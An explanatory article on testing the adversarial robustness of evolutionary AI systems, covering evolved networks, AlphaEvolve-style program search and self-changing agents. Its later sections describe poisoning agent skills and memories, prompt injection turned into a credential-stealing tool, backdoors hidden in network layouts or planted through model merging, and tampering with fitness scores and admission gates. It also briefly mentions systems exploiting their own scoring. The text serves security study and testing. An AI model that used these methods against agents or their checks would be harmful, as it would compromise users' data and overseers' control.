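# Adversarial robustness of evolutionary AI systems and how to test it

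## Evolutionary AI systems and the basic terms of adversarial testing

An evolutionary AI system improves through repeated variation, scoring and selection. Software makes altered copies of the current system, measures how well each copy performs, and builds the next round from the better ones. Researchers were evolving small neural networks by the early 1990s, and since about 2023 they have also used large language models to write the alterations. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Testers measure it by attacking the system and counting how often the attack works.

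Adversarial testing is awkward to apply to evolutionary AI systems because an attack test needs a fixed target, and an evolutionary system's network structure, code or memory can be different a week after it passes. How far the old result still applies depends on what changed and on the rule used to accept the change.

### The evolutionary loop

A small image classifier is enough to show all the parts. It takes a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and outputs one of ten labels, such as "truck" or "frog". An evolutionary algorithm, rather than an engineer, chooses its sequence of layers. In *DENSER*, Assunção, Lourenço and colleagues (2018) built such a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 labelled photographs.

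The loop starts from a population, which in DENSER is 100 randomly generated networks. DENSER represents each network as an ordered list of layers and their settings. Convolution layers respond to local patterns, pooling layers shrink the image, fully connected layers combine all their inputs, and a final layer gives each label a probability.

Fitness is the score the software uses to compare candidates. Each network trains for ten passes over 42,500 images, and its fitness is its best accuracy on another 7,500 images (the validation set). Selection uses these scores to choose parents. DENSER does this through small tournaments, in which it draws three networks at random and takes the fittest. It also copies the best network of each generation unchanged into the next.

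Variation then makes the children. A mutation can add a random layer, remove one, copy one to another position, or alter a layer's settings. Crossover takes two parents and swaps parts of their lists. (Copying has a catch. The copies share their settings, so a later mutation to one of them alters all of them, and a single edit to the list can change the network in several places.)

Finally, a child inherits its parents' layers and settings, so a layer that first appeared in generation 12 may still be in the winner of generation 100. In DENSER, each new network learns its own weights instead of inheriting trained ones.

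Suppose network A has two convolution layers, a pooling layer and a fully connected layer, and classifies 5,400 of the 7,500 validation images correctly, or 72%. A mutation adds a third convolution layer, and the resulting child, network B, classifies 5,550 correctly, or 74%. B beats A in any tournament where the two meet, and its layer list spreads through the population. Nobody has measured how either network behaves under attack, and B may well be easier to fool than A.

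Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of evolutionary attacks, defences and self-changing systems, write one turn of this loop in three steps. With Pₜ for the population at generation t and F for the fitness function:

- parents: Mₜ = S(Pₜ; F)
- children: Qₜ = V(Mₜ)
- next population: Pₜ₊₁ = E(Pₜ ∪ Qₜ; F)

S is the selection of parents, V is variation, and E determines which of the old and new candidates survive. S and E both depend on fitness, so the system selects for robustness only if someone includes it in F.

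DENSER ran for 100 generations, so it compared up to 10,000 networks on the same validation images. Some will score well partly by luck with those images. Assunção and colleagues therefore kept a further 10,000 test images out of evolution, because accuracy reported on the validation images would be biased. They also note that their fitness function, which scores networks after ten passes of training, may favour networks that learn fast over networks that would end up more accurate.

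When evolution ended, the researchers retrained the best network of each run for 400 passes on the training and validation images together. These networks averaged 88.41% accuracy on the test images, and 92.51% with a better learning-rate schedule. The network someone would deploy therefore has weights that no network had during the search. If a version is the complete state of a system at one moment (weights, structure, code, tools, memory), the ten-pass network from the search and the 400-pass network are two versions with the same layers. An attack test on the ten-pass network therefore does not test the version that would be deployed.

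### What evolves: networks, programs and agents

DENSER belongs to the oldest family, evolved neural networks. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which evolves a network's connection weights and structure together. A NEAT genome lists the network's connections, each with its two end points, weight and an on/off switch. One kind of mutation adds a connection. Another splits a connection by inserting a node, with a weight of 1 going in and the old weight coming out, so that the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first. The starting networks have no hidden nodes, and structure accumulates only where it helps. On XOR, a toy problem that requires at least one hidden node, all 100 runs succeeded, taking 32 generations and using 2.35 hidden nodes on average.

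NEAT also gives every new connection the next number from a global counter, and descendants that inherit the connection keep its number. Stanley and Miikkulainen needed these numbers to line up matching parts of two differently shaped parents before crossover, but the numbers also record the ancestry of each part. A version together with the ancestors from which it inherited its parts is a lineage, and anyone who finds a flaw in one network will want to know which relatives carry it.

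*NSGA-Net* (Lu, Whalen and colleagues, 2018) encodes a network as a string of bits that specify which operations connect to which. Each mutation flips at most one bit, and crossover preserves whatever the two parents have in common. Selection favours networks with low error and networks that need little computation. These goals conflict, so the search returns a range of networks that trade accuracy against computation, and a robustness figure for one of them does not transfer to its neighbours. The search also keeps an archive of past candidates. In its final stage, it fits a statistical model to all the networks it has evaluated and samples new ones from that model, so a network that dropped out of the population long ago can still influence a new one.

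The second family consists of programs whose source code evolves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known case. A user supplies the problem, a seed program that already works, even if poorly, and an evaluator that can score any proposed solution. Language models receive some of the better programs so far and write modified versions. The evaluator runs and scores these, and a database stores the results and selects programs for the next prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the fitness function. The changes can be far larger than a flipped bit. To reach a faster method of matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve rewrote several components of a program over 15 mutations.

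These programs are used in practice. One evolved rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further uses in chip design and in the storage routines of the Spanner database. The AlphaEvolve system has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to an updated version of *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

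Such runs do not always improve code steadily. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open-source or published frameworks on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. About 30% of the lines of code added during search were byte-for-byte copies of lines the search had deleted. They were studying performance, not security, but the finding implies that a vulnerability could return after the search deletes the line containing it. They also rescored 30 runs on the programming contests' hidden tests. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that a better public score did not bring a better hidden one. On one problem, a framework's public score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points.

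The third family is agents that change themselves. An agent here is a language model with instructions, a memory and tools, which acts over many steps. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) distinguishes four parts of an agent that can evolve: the model's parameters, its memory of past interactions, its tools, and its workflow (the order in which steps or cooperating agents run). In *EvoTest* (2025), an agent attempts the same task several times, and between attempts an evolution step revises its prompt, memory, settings and tool-use routines. Dong and colleagues' system, HarnessBank, leaves the language model unchanged and evolves only the surrounding prompts, knowledge, tools and control code. Those that pass a screening step go into a bank that later rounds build on.

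AlphaEvolve's makers also call it an agent, so it can be confused with self-changing agents. AlphaEvolve changes a program that somebody else will use, while a self-changing agent changes the system that will handle the next request.

### Evolution that stops and evolution that goes on

For testing, the family an evolutionary system belongs to matters less than when its evolution ends. The DENSER classifier stops evolving before anyone uses it, as does a scheduling rule that engineers take from AlphaEvolve and install. The first is then an ordinary neural network and the second is ordinary code, so testers can attack them with the methods they use for any other network or code. Their evolutionary history may explain a weakness, but it does not make the test results out of date.

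When an agent writes to its own memory after every job, testers can copy its state, switch off updates and attack the copy. The result is valid for that copy but may not hold for the agent in use, which keeps changing. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes change during a task from change between tasks, and both make testing harder. If an EvoTest agent faces the same attack in ten successive attempts, each attempt may test a different version of the agent, in which case the average result does not describe any single version.

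Both networks and agents can keep evolving after deployment, or stay fixed. odNEAT, a variant of NEAT, runs the whole evolutionary loop aboard robots while they carry out their tasks, and a developer can freeze any agent by disabling its updates. The question to ask about a deployed system is whether anything it does can alter the version that runs later.

### The state-update rule

Dong and colleagues give a compact rule for systems that go on evolving. Let sₜ be the state of the system at step t, including its model, memories, skills, safeguards and archives, and let uₜ be a proposed update. Then

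sₜ₊₁ = Φ(sₜ, uₜ)  if G(uₜ; sₜ) = 1
sₜ₊₁ = sₜ  if G(uₜ; sₜ) = 0

Φ applies the update. G is the admission gate, the rule or test that determines whether a proposed change becomes part of the system. If G returns 1, the next state is the old state with the update applied, and if it returns 0, the state stays the same.

The owner of the image classifier could let it keep evolving after release. In that case, the state is the current network, the update is "insert a third convolution layer", and the gate returns 1 if validation accuracy rises. Once the update is accepted, the next proposal starts from the three-layer network. Dong and colleagues treat this inheritance, in which an accepted change affects the state available to later versions, as the defining feature of self-evolving AI. They also worry that it lets unsafe memories or unreliable skills build up over time.

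The gate takes two arguments, the update and the agent's current state, because whether an update is safe can depend on the state it joins. A tool that reads a user's email may be harmless in an agent that cannot send anything out, and a tool that sends messages may be harmless in an agent with no private data. An agent that acquires both can leak the email. A gate that examines each new tool separately will admit both, but one that tests the whole resulting version may catch the risk.

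Write R(s) for the robustness of state s under some fixed attack. A test before release measures R(s₀). Users and regulators care whether R(sₜ) stays above some threshold for every t that the system reaches in use, and R(s₀) alone gives no support for that claim. An argument by induction could support it. If s₀ passes, and the gate never admits an update that turns a passing state into a failing one, then every later state passes too, provided that all changes go through the gate. Testers would then need to examine the gate instead of an endless series of future versions. The argument fails for the classifier above because its gate checks only accuracy on clean images.

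### The vocabulary of attack

R(s) requires a definition of attack. Dong and colleagues describe the attacker's task for a model f, an input x and its correct label y as finding the change δ, from a permitted set Δ, that maximizes the loss ℓ(f(x + δ), y), a measure of how wrong the output is. The table applies the standard terms to the image classifier, using invented numbers. Before any attack, the classifier labels 9,200 of 10,000 test photographs correctly.

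| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial example | An input altered, usually slightly, so that the system gets it wrong | A photograph of a truck with faint added noise, which the classifier labels "frog" |
| Perturbation limit | The largest alteration the attacker may make | No pixel value may move by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 |
| Robust accuracy | The share of test inputs still handled correctly under a stated attack and limit | 4,100 of the 10,000 photographs still get the right label: 41% |
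| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal | The attacker tries the 9,200 correctly labelled photographs and flips 5,100: 55% |
| White-box access | The attacker can read the system's internals | With the layers and weights in hand, the attacker computes which pixel changes raise the loss fastest |
| Black-box access | The attacker can only send inputs and read outputs | The attacker uploads altered photographs to a website and reads the labels |
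| Adaptive attack | An attack designed or optimised against the particular system or defence | The owner blurs every photograph first, so the attacker optimises noise that survives blurring |
| Poisoning | Corrupting the data, feedback or stored material from which a system learns or evolves | The attacker slips mislabelled trucks into the training images |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | The classifier works normally but labels anything with a small yellow square "frog" |

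The 41% and the 55% come from the same attack but do not add up to 100, because the first is a share of all photographs and the second is a share of only those the classifier got right before the attack. Published figures use both conventions, so a success rate should be reported with its denominator. Robust accuracy should be reported with the attack used to measure it, because real attacks only approximate the worst δ and a better attacker can only lower the figure.

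Black-box attacks differ in how much of the model's output they can access. Dong and colleagues list GenAttack, which uses the probability that the model assigns to each label, and EvoIBA, which uses only the top label. The limits on changing an input also vary by domain. An altered sentence must usually keep its meaning, and an altered malware program must usually still run.

Both of those attacks are evolutionary. They keep a population of candidate perturbations, score them by their effect on the target, and breed new candidates from the best. In the literature, "evolutionary attack" therefore usually refers to the attacker's search method, and the target is often an ordinary fixed model.

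For a target that evolves, the important distinction in the table is between attacks that change the system's state and attacks that don't. An adversarial photograph fools sₜ once and has no further effect if the system stores nothing. Poisoning changes what the system learns from or keeps, so its effects can appear in sₜ₊₁ and pass to later states.

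## Where an attacker can act on a system that evolves

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can act on. Testers write one before attacking a system because a robustness figure is meaningless without it. The example classifier's 41% robust accuracy applies to an attacker who can only change each pixel value by up to 8. For a system that evolves, testers also need to specify whether the attack's effect lasts after the attacker has gone.

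*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for teams of language-model agents that divide up a task and call outside tools such as web search. The attacker tries to make the team's task fail. It controls the tool channel of one agent, so it sees each call that agent makes and can replace the result, but it may alter at most three results per task. It cannot read the messages between agents or inspect any agent's internals. The attacker, a language model that learns from its own earlier successes, cut one team's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 67.5% to 38.6%. Only the attacker evolved, while the team stayed fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether the damage would have carried over into later tasks.

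*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), distinguishes four aims. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system, make it produce wrong or attacker-chosen outputs, extract private information from it, or get round the restrictions its owner has placed on its use. The report also classifies attackers by what they know, with a grey-box range between white-box and black-box access in which the attacker knows, say, a network's layers but not its weights. These categories also apply to evolving systems, but the attacker can tamper with different things, which are easiest to list by following the steps of the evolutionary loop.

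### Round the loop

An attacker can act through the inputs the system handles in use, either by sending it a request or by editing a web page, document or tool result that it will read. If the system learns from these inputs, the attacker can also affect how it behaves later. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that monitors industrial plants for intrusions. Operators often retrain it on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal behaviour shifts over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining teaches the software to accept them, so it later fails to detect the real attack.

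Tampering with fitness feedback can take surprisingly little. In the earlier example, network B beat network A by 5,550 correct validation images to 5,400. Suppose an attacker can change labels in the validation set and knows how both networks answer. There must be at least 150 images that B gets right and A gets wrong. If the attacker relabels 76 of them to match A's wrong answers, each one takes a point from B and gives a point to A. A now leads by 5,476 to 5,474, and the attacker has touched about 1% of the set. Restoring the labels afterwards does not bring B back. If B lost its tournaments in the meantime, its third convolution layer went with it, and the later population descends from A. In an agent, the equivalents of those labels are user ratings, test cases and the verdicts of a language model acting as judge. (A system can also learn to exploit its own scoring with no attacker present,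 which is a separate problem.)

DENSER varies its candidates through a few kinds of random edit, which an attacker could influence only by changing the software. When a language model writes the changes, an attacker can also target the model, its instructions, and whatever it reads before writing. In AlphaEvolve, a comment planted in one stored program could reach the model that writes the next. Someone who controls the model influences every candidate until the owner replaces the model, and candidates that the system accepted before then stay in the system.

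An archive can bring an attacker's contribution back into use. An attacker needs database access to write to the archive directly, but if an agent stores its own experiences, an ordinary user can add entries by influencing what it experiences. A poisoned entry stays until someone finds it, and deleting it may not be enough. NSGA-Net and the coding frameworks that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded can both bring back discarded material. Whoever removes the entry also has to trace what the system built from it.

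Most attackers will craft an update that passes the admission gate. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early filter for poisoned training data, which acts as an admission gate by dropping any sample whose addition lowers the model's accuracy. A backdoor sample would probably get through, because a good backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on clean inputs. An attacker can do more damage by changing the gate itself, which is possible if the gate's code or settings belong to the state sₜ that updates can rewrite. One accepted update then weakens the gate G for every later one, and the inductive argument for trusting later versions fails at that step.

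Finally, agents share things: skill libraries, models, messages. An attacker who has fooled one participant can reach others without any access to them. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a malicious email that gets the model inside an email program to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list. Cleaning one agent achieves little if it reloads the same skill from the common library next morning. (Measuring how far such an attack spreads means following many versions at once.)

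### Backdoors in a network's structure

Backdoors are usually stored in a network's weights. The attacker trains the network on images that carry a trigger and a wrong label, and the network learns to associate the two. Some evolutionary searches remove such backdoors as a side effect. DENSER does so because its networks inherit no trained weights.

An architectural backdoor is instead built into the network's layout. Broadly, the attacker adds a side path that works without trained weights. The path has almost no effect on ordinary images, but when the trigger appears, the path's signal overwhelms those from the rest of the network.

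*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared this design with two weight-based attacks, BadNets and Handcrafted. The researchers put each backdoor into a copy of VGG-11, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, and checked that each worked more than 90% of the time. Then, as a defender might, they wiped the weights and retrained the networks to recognise faces. The trigger now affected the BadNets and Handcrafted networks no more than it affected a clean one, but the architectural backdoor still worked. The trigger cut that network's accuracy eightfold, to the level of chance, and made it label every face "Will Smith". Without the trigger, the network was only modestly less accurate than it should have been.

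That modest loss of accuracy matters for evolution, because selection on accuracy would disfavor any structure that lowers it. Mutation might also cut the side path by accident. But the path survives retraining, which clears ordinary backdoors, so retraining the winner for 400 passes, as DENSER does, would not remove it. The 2022 experiment retrained one fixed layout without mutation or selection, so it does not show whether the path would survive evolution.

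An attacker can also find a malicious layout by automated search instead of designing it by hand. Pang and colleagues (2023) used architecture search, the kind of procedure that DENSER automates, to look for layouts that a trigger can exploit whatever weights the network later learns. Their method needs no poisoned training data, and the layouts it finds consist of ordinary operations, so a reviewer has no obviously foreign part to spot. This version is more worrying for an evolutionary system because someone who could alter the fitness function might breed the weakness into the population, and each network would still look like the product of a normal search.

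*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that backdoors hidden in a network's individual operations also survive full retraining. It adds that no mainstream collection of test models labels the malicious parts of a structure in detail, and that benchmarks rarely cover backdoors designed by automated search. To test whether a detector works on evolved networks, testers will probably have to plant the backdoors themselves.

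### Poisoned memories, skills and tools

For agents, the inherited material is mostly text and code. A skill is a saved procedure, written as instructions or a program, that the agent loads when a similar task comes up. Many agents divide the work between an evolver, which writes skills from records of finished tasks, and a solver, which uses the skills.

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes earlier attacks that targeted an agent's memory. AgentPoison (2024) put malicious records directly into long-term memory, which requires access to that memory. MINJA (2025) used only ordinary queries to get the agent to write the records itself. MemoryGraft and Zombie Agents then planted them in outside content that the agent would read and remember. The paper's own attack also uses only queries, but it targets the evolver, which condenses the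 records of those queries into a skill. This difference matters because the solver reads a memory as context but loads a skill as guidance on how to proceed.

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) distinguishes two things an attacker might want from such a skill. One is an unwanted extra alongside a correct answer, such as a malicious link or an unauthorised tool call. The other is a wrong answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a misreported figure in a financial report. Wrong answers are harder to achieve because evolution favours skills that solve tasks. It does not select against the extras if the fitness score checks only whether the answer is right, so a skill that answers correctly and also leaks a file gets the full score. Both attacks require only modest access, because users and outside sources supply many of the tasks from which such agents evolve, and an attacker can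 submit some too.

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) measures the first stage of such an attack, in which the target behaviour gets into a saved skill. The attacker supplied 10% of the task records that SkillClaw, a skill-evolving system, learned from, and the behaviour was saved in 546 of 600 trials (91%). The success rate varied widely across the six evolvers, from 70 of 100 trials to all 100. It also varied across the four target behaviours. Three could pass for routine advice on workflow, clean-up or reporting in spreadsheet work, and each of these was saved in 137 to 146 of 150 trials. The fourth was saved in 124 of 150. In a separate test in which the evolver had to create a skill rather than revise one, the attack succeeded in 490 of 600 trials.

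These figures count only saved skills. A saved skill causes harm only if a solver later loads it on a task where it matters and acts on it. If that happened for half of the saved skills, an embedding rate of 91% would mean a harm rate of about 45%. Published attack success rates for evolving agents may refer to any of these stages, so readers can't meaningfully compare two papers until they have checked which stage each one measures.

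Two attacks show why filtering incoming text is a weak defence. *SkillJack* (2026) exploits the extraction step, which rewrites experience into skills. Because this step compresses and generalises, it can turn a poisoned record into a clean-looking skill. The researchers compared openly malicious wording with wording that framed the same action as a policy. On two independently built systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, the extraction step filtered out or exposed the openly malicious version but let the policy version through.

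*SkillPoison* (2026) describes an attack that uses no false or malicious records. Every experience the attacker contributes is a valid success, but the evolver keeps the behaviour and loses the conditions under which it was right. Suppose an agent handles ten refunds of under £20 for long-standing customers, and company rules let it skip the manager's approval in each case. An evolver might summarise these as "issue refunds without asking for approval". A filter that checks the ten records would pass them, because each refund followed the rules. Only a test of the resulting skill, such as on a £2,000 refund, would reveal the problem.

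When a skill is a program, an attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent of anything, because the agent only has to run the skill. In *EVOMAL* (2026), coding agents wrote malicious code into their own skill store, read it back on later tasks and spread it from there. The researchers got the code to run in six production coding agents. Defences meant for reused skills failed to detect newly created ones, since they assume that malicious code comes in a package someone else wrote. *EVOMAL* also reports that detection studies have found attacker-written skills already in circulation.

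Dong and colleagues describe the move from ordinary evolutionary search to self-evolution as a shift from choosing a good candidate to controlling which changes may persist. For skills, that control has to be based on what a change does once installed, because its wording and origin are weak evidence of its effects.

### Backdoors that arrive by merging

Model merging combines several trained models into one by arithmetic on their weights. It does for trained language models roughly what crossover does for DENSER's layer lists, and it is cheap, because nobody has to train anything again. *RogueMerge* (2026) describes the standard set-up. Participants start from the same base model, with weights θ_base, and each trains a copy for one task. The merged model adds up what each of them changed:

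θ_merged = θ_base + Σᵢ cᵢ(θᵢ − θ_base)

Here θᵢ are the weights of participant i's model, and the coefficient cᵢ sets how much that model counts.

*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as another such difference, b = θ_backdoored − θ_clean, between the weights of the same model trained with and without the backdoor. Adding b to a model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. If participant k submits θₖ + b instead of θₖ, the formula gives the original merged weights plus cₖb, which is b/3 when three models are weighted equally.

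Whether a third is enough depends on b, because a network's behaviour does not scale in proportion to its weights. Attackers have therefore worked on backdoors that withstand dilution. *Backdoor Vectors* combines several backdoors into one stronger one. The paper attributes the weakness to the shared base model. Merging requires every participant to have the base model's full weights, so an attacker has white-box access from the start and can test merges privately beforehand.

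Merging can also create a backdoor that none of the parent models has. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that survive a merge from those that appear only after one. MergeBackdoor, an earlier attack of the second type, merged several benign models into a backdoored one, but the attacker had to control all of them. The 2026 paper addresses the more realistic case in which the attacker contributes one seemingly safe model and strangers contribute the rest.

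Triggers have also given defenders something to look for. As *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points out, BadMerging needs a visible patch in the image, and Merge Hijacking needs particular words in the prompt. The paper's own attack, TrojanMerge, plants components in the contributed models so that the merged model loses its safety training. *RogueMerge* extends the attacker's aims to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) and extracting hidden instructions.

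Every contributed model may pass the gate on its own even if the merged model would fail. The gate therefore has to test the merged model, just as it has to test the email-reading and message-sending tools together.

### Twenty-five cells and a test of two frameworks

A security analysis from June 2026 tries to map all of these access points for self-evolving agents. Its grid has a row for each of five modules: the language model, the "cognitive resources" (instructions and memory), the tools, the agent's design of itself (including its workflow and safeguards), and the group of agents it belongs to. The five columns are the stages of an update: the owner sets the system up, the system proposes a change, evaluates it and commits it to its state, and the changed system serves users. For example, the cell for tools and evaluation contains scoring that favours dangerous tools, and the cell for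 self-design and proposal contains updates that rewrite a safeguard.

For each of the 25 cells, the analysts listed the interfaces an attacker could reach, the attacks that exist or seem plausible, the point at which current defences fail, and what evolution adds. They concluded that 17 cells face critical threats and have no defence that is even partly effective. That number is their judgement from reading the literature and does not measure how often attacks happen or what they cost. A team that drew the rows differently would get a different fraction. The grid is more useful as a checklist, because a tester who fills it in for one system will probably notice a route of attack that the system's designers forgot.

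The analysis also ranks attackers by the access they need, from the chat window at the low end to the supply chain, the models and packages from which the developer builds the system. Lasting corruption traditionally required supply-chain access, but in a self-evolving agent a single chat message can cause it if the message survives selection.

The analysts then tested two open-source assistants that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. Each had at least 140,000 stars on GitHub. In Hermes, evolution is always on. Every few turns, a background review reads the conversation and writes or refines skills as executable files. OpenClaw learns only through optional plug-ins, stores what it learns as data instead of code, and asks the user before adding a capability.

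Researchers wrote 40 payloads, ten each against integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, and tested them on the assistants Hermes and OpenClaw. They ran each payload three times in each assistant with GPT-5, a model from 2025. In Hermes, a scanner checks skills that a user installs from the public hub, but by default it does not check skills from the background review. All 40 payloads persisted through the background review in all three runs. On the hub route, the scanner blocked one payload. In one of the three runs, it also flagged three others but did not stop them. OpenClaw wrote none of the 40 to disk and instead queued each one for the user's consent.

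In one case, the assistant retrieved a document containing hidden instructions, and the review turned them into a tool that looked like a login check but sent credentials to an outside address. Another case barely involved an attacker. A user confided that work had become overwhelming, and the review wrote a skill for detecting signs of psychological distress. Successor agents would inherit that skill.

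These results show convincingly that a scanner gives no protection on a route that bypasses it. They also show that switching it on would not have helped much, since it caught only one of 40 payloads where it did run. The evidence that always-on evolution causes the difference is weaker, because the results cover only two frameworks, which also differ in many other ways. The analysts picked the payload scenarios, so 40 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often a typical attack would persist. The OpenClaw result counts payloads in the approval queue as blocked, but nobody tested whether a busy user would approve them all and let them in.

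The analysis also contains careless inconsistencies in its numbers. It lists four exposed cells for Hermes in one place and seven in another, against two for OpenClaw, so the ratio between the two frameworks appears as both 2 and 3.5. The conclusion's figure of five out of eight payloads blocked by the Hermes scanner does not fit the experiment. Even so, the direction of the main finding agrees with the SkillClaw trials, where a different team, system and attack produced embedding rates between 70% and 100%.

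### What the NIST taxonomy covers

Vassilev and colleagues published their taxonomy in March 2025, before most of the skill-poisoning work. They cover attacks on fixed systems thoroughly and include several of the attacks above. They discuss architectural backdoors briefly, assuming an attacker with access to the model's design or training environment, such as a cloud company that trains the model for a client. They also include poisoned third-party models, whose backdoors can persist through further training; poisoned knowledge bases, where a single document can be enough; and self-propagating prompts. They cover agents briefly and describe security research on them as early-stage.

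The taxonomy's index of attacks has no entry for model merging or for tools and skills that agents write themselves. A tester could file a malicious merge under model poisoning, and a poisoned skill partly under indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and partly under data poisoning. Tampering with fitness feedback resembles poisoning human feedback during training. Tampering with a gate would fall under control of the source code, if the gate is ordinary software. The existing categories therefore cover most of these attacks, but a tester who used only the index would not check whether an attack in one category turns into an attack in another.

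This is because the taxonomy sorts attacks by stage, and its main stages are training and deployment. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. This is hard to achieve against a fixed model, since the attacker must get data into the training set and later present the trigger. The difficulty disappears when an agent learns from use, because the same customer can send the messages that become a skill in March and the message that triggers it in April.

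### A threat model for an agent that writes its own tools

The table fills in a threat model for an invented agent in a company's accounts department. The agent reads invoices that suppliers email and prepares a payment file for the bank. After every tenth job, a review step reads the job records and writes or revises small programs in a tool folder. The purchasing department's agent loads tools from the same folder. The budget of 3 invoices in 30 matches the 10% share in the SkillClaw trials. The table separates success into three levels so that a saved tool is not counted as a stolen payment.

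| Entry | For this agent |
| --- | --- |
| Version under test | A frozen copy of the language model, instructions, memory, 14 tools and gate settings, as they stood on 1 March |
| What can change afterwards | Memory and tools. The agent cannot alter its language model or the gate |
| Who attacks | A supplier, or someone who has taken over a supplier's email account |
| What the attacker wants | An integrity violation: invoices with a certain reference code get paid into the attacker's account, and all other invoices go through normally |
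| What the attacker knows | Grey-box: the agent writes tools from past jobs. The attacker cannot see the tools, the model or the job records |
| Inputs in use | Open to the attacker, who writes the invoices |
| Fitness feedback | Partly open. The review step counts a job as a success if nobody complains, and the attacker can refrain from complaining |
| Source of variation | Reachable only through the job records, which quote the invoices |
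| Archive | No direct access. Tools based on the attacker's invoices can enter the folder |
| Admission gate | The attacker cannot change it. It checks that a new tool runs and handles ten old invoices correctly, none of which has the reference code |
| Shared material | The purchasing agent will load any tool that enters the folder |
| What the attacker can spend | 3 of every 30 invoices for two weeks, then one invoice with the reference code a month later |
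| Does it last? | Yes. A poisoned tool stays until someone deletes it along with any tools that the agent derived from it |
| Success, level 1 | A tool with the attacker's behaviour enters the folder |
| Success, level 2 | Either agent runs that tool on an invoice with the reference code |
| Success, level 3 | The attacker's account number reaches the payment file |
| Outside this threat model | Dishonest staff, a backdoored language model, merged models |

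## Attacking one frozen version

Once testers have a threat model, they can attack a frozen copy of the system. Unlike an image classifier, an agent may change during an attack by writing to its memory, so testers have to restore the saved copy before every attempt. For the accounts agent, that means going back to its state of 1 March.

Most of the method comes from research on image classifiers, where the attacker's task is a well-defined optimisation problem.

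### The worst case

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of what testers would like to know:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The maximum represents the attacker's search for the permitted altered version x′ that gives the classifier f the highest loss L. E averages that loss over photographs x and their correct labels y, D measures the distance between the original and the altered version, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs for which the classifier labels every permitted version correctly.

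Nobody can check every permitted version of even a small photograph. A 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to 8 whole steps in either direction, the number of permitted versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

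Testers therefore run an attack, which is a directed search for a bad x′. If the search finds one, the photograph is not robust. If it finds nothing, the photograph may be robust or the search may have been too weak. The measured robust accuracy counts both cases as robust, so ignoring sampling error, it is an upper bound on the true figure, which for the example classifier is at most 41%. Sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way on 1,000 images when accuracy is around 50%. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every permitted alteration.

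### One step, then many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With white-box access, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker then moves every value by the full limit in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

With a limit of 8, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient is positive and 112 if it is negative. This takes one gradient computation, but it relies on the loss rising linearly all the way to the limit, which it often doesn't.

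Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
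3. Apply the projection Π, which pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
4. Repeat, for example 50 times, then restart from other random points. The attack succeeds if any run finds a wrong label.

The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same procedure starting from the original image. Both methods can limit either the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an L2 limit, the attacker follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of using only its signs.

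To test whether PGD gets close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies only on gradients. They also trained networks on the altered images that PGD produced, a method now known as adversarial training. Later attacks have lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack only slightly, from 47.04% to 44.04%, but PGD gave badly misleading results for many other networks.

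### AutoAttack

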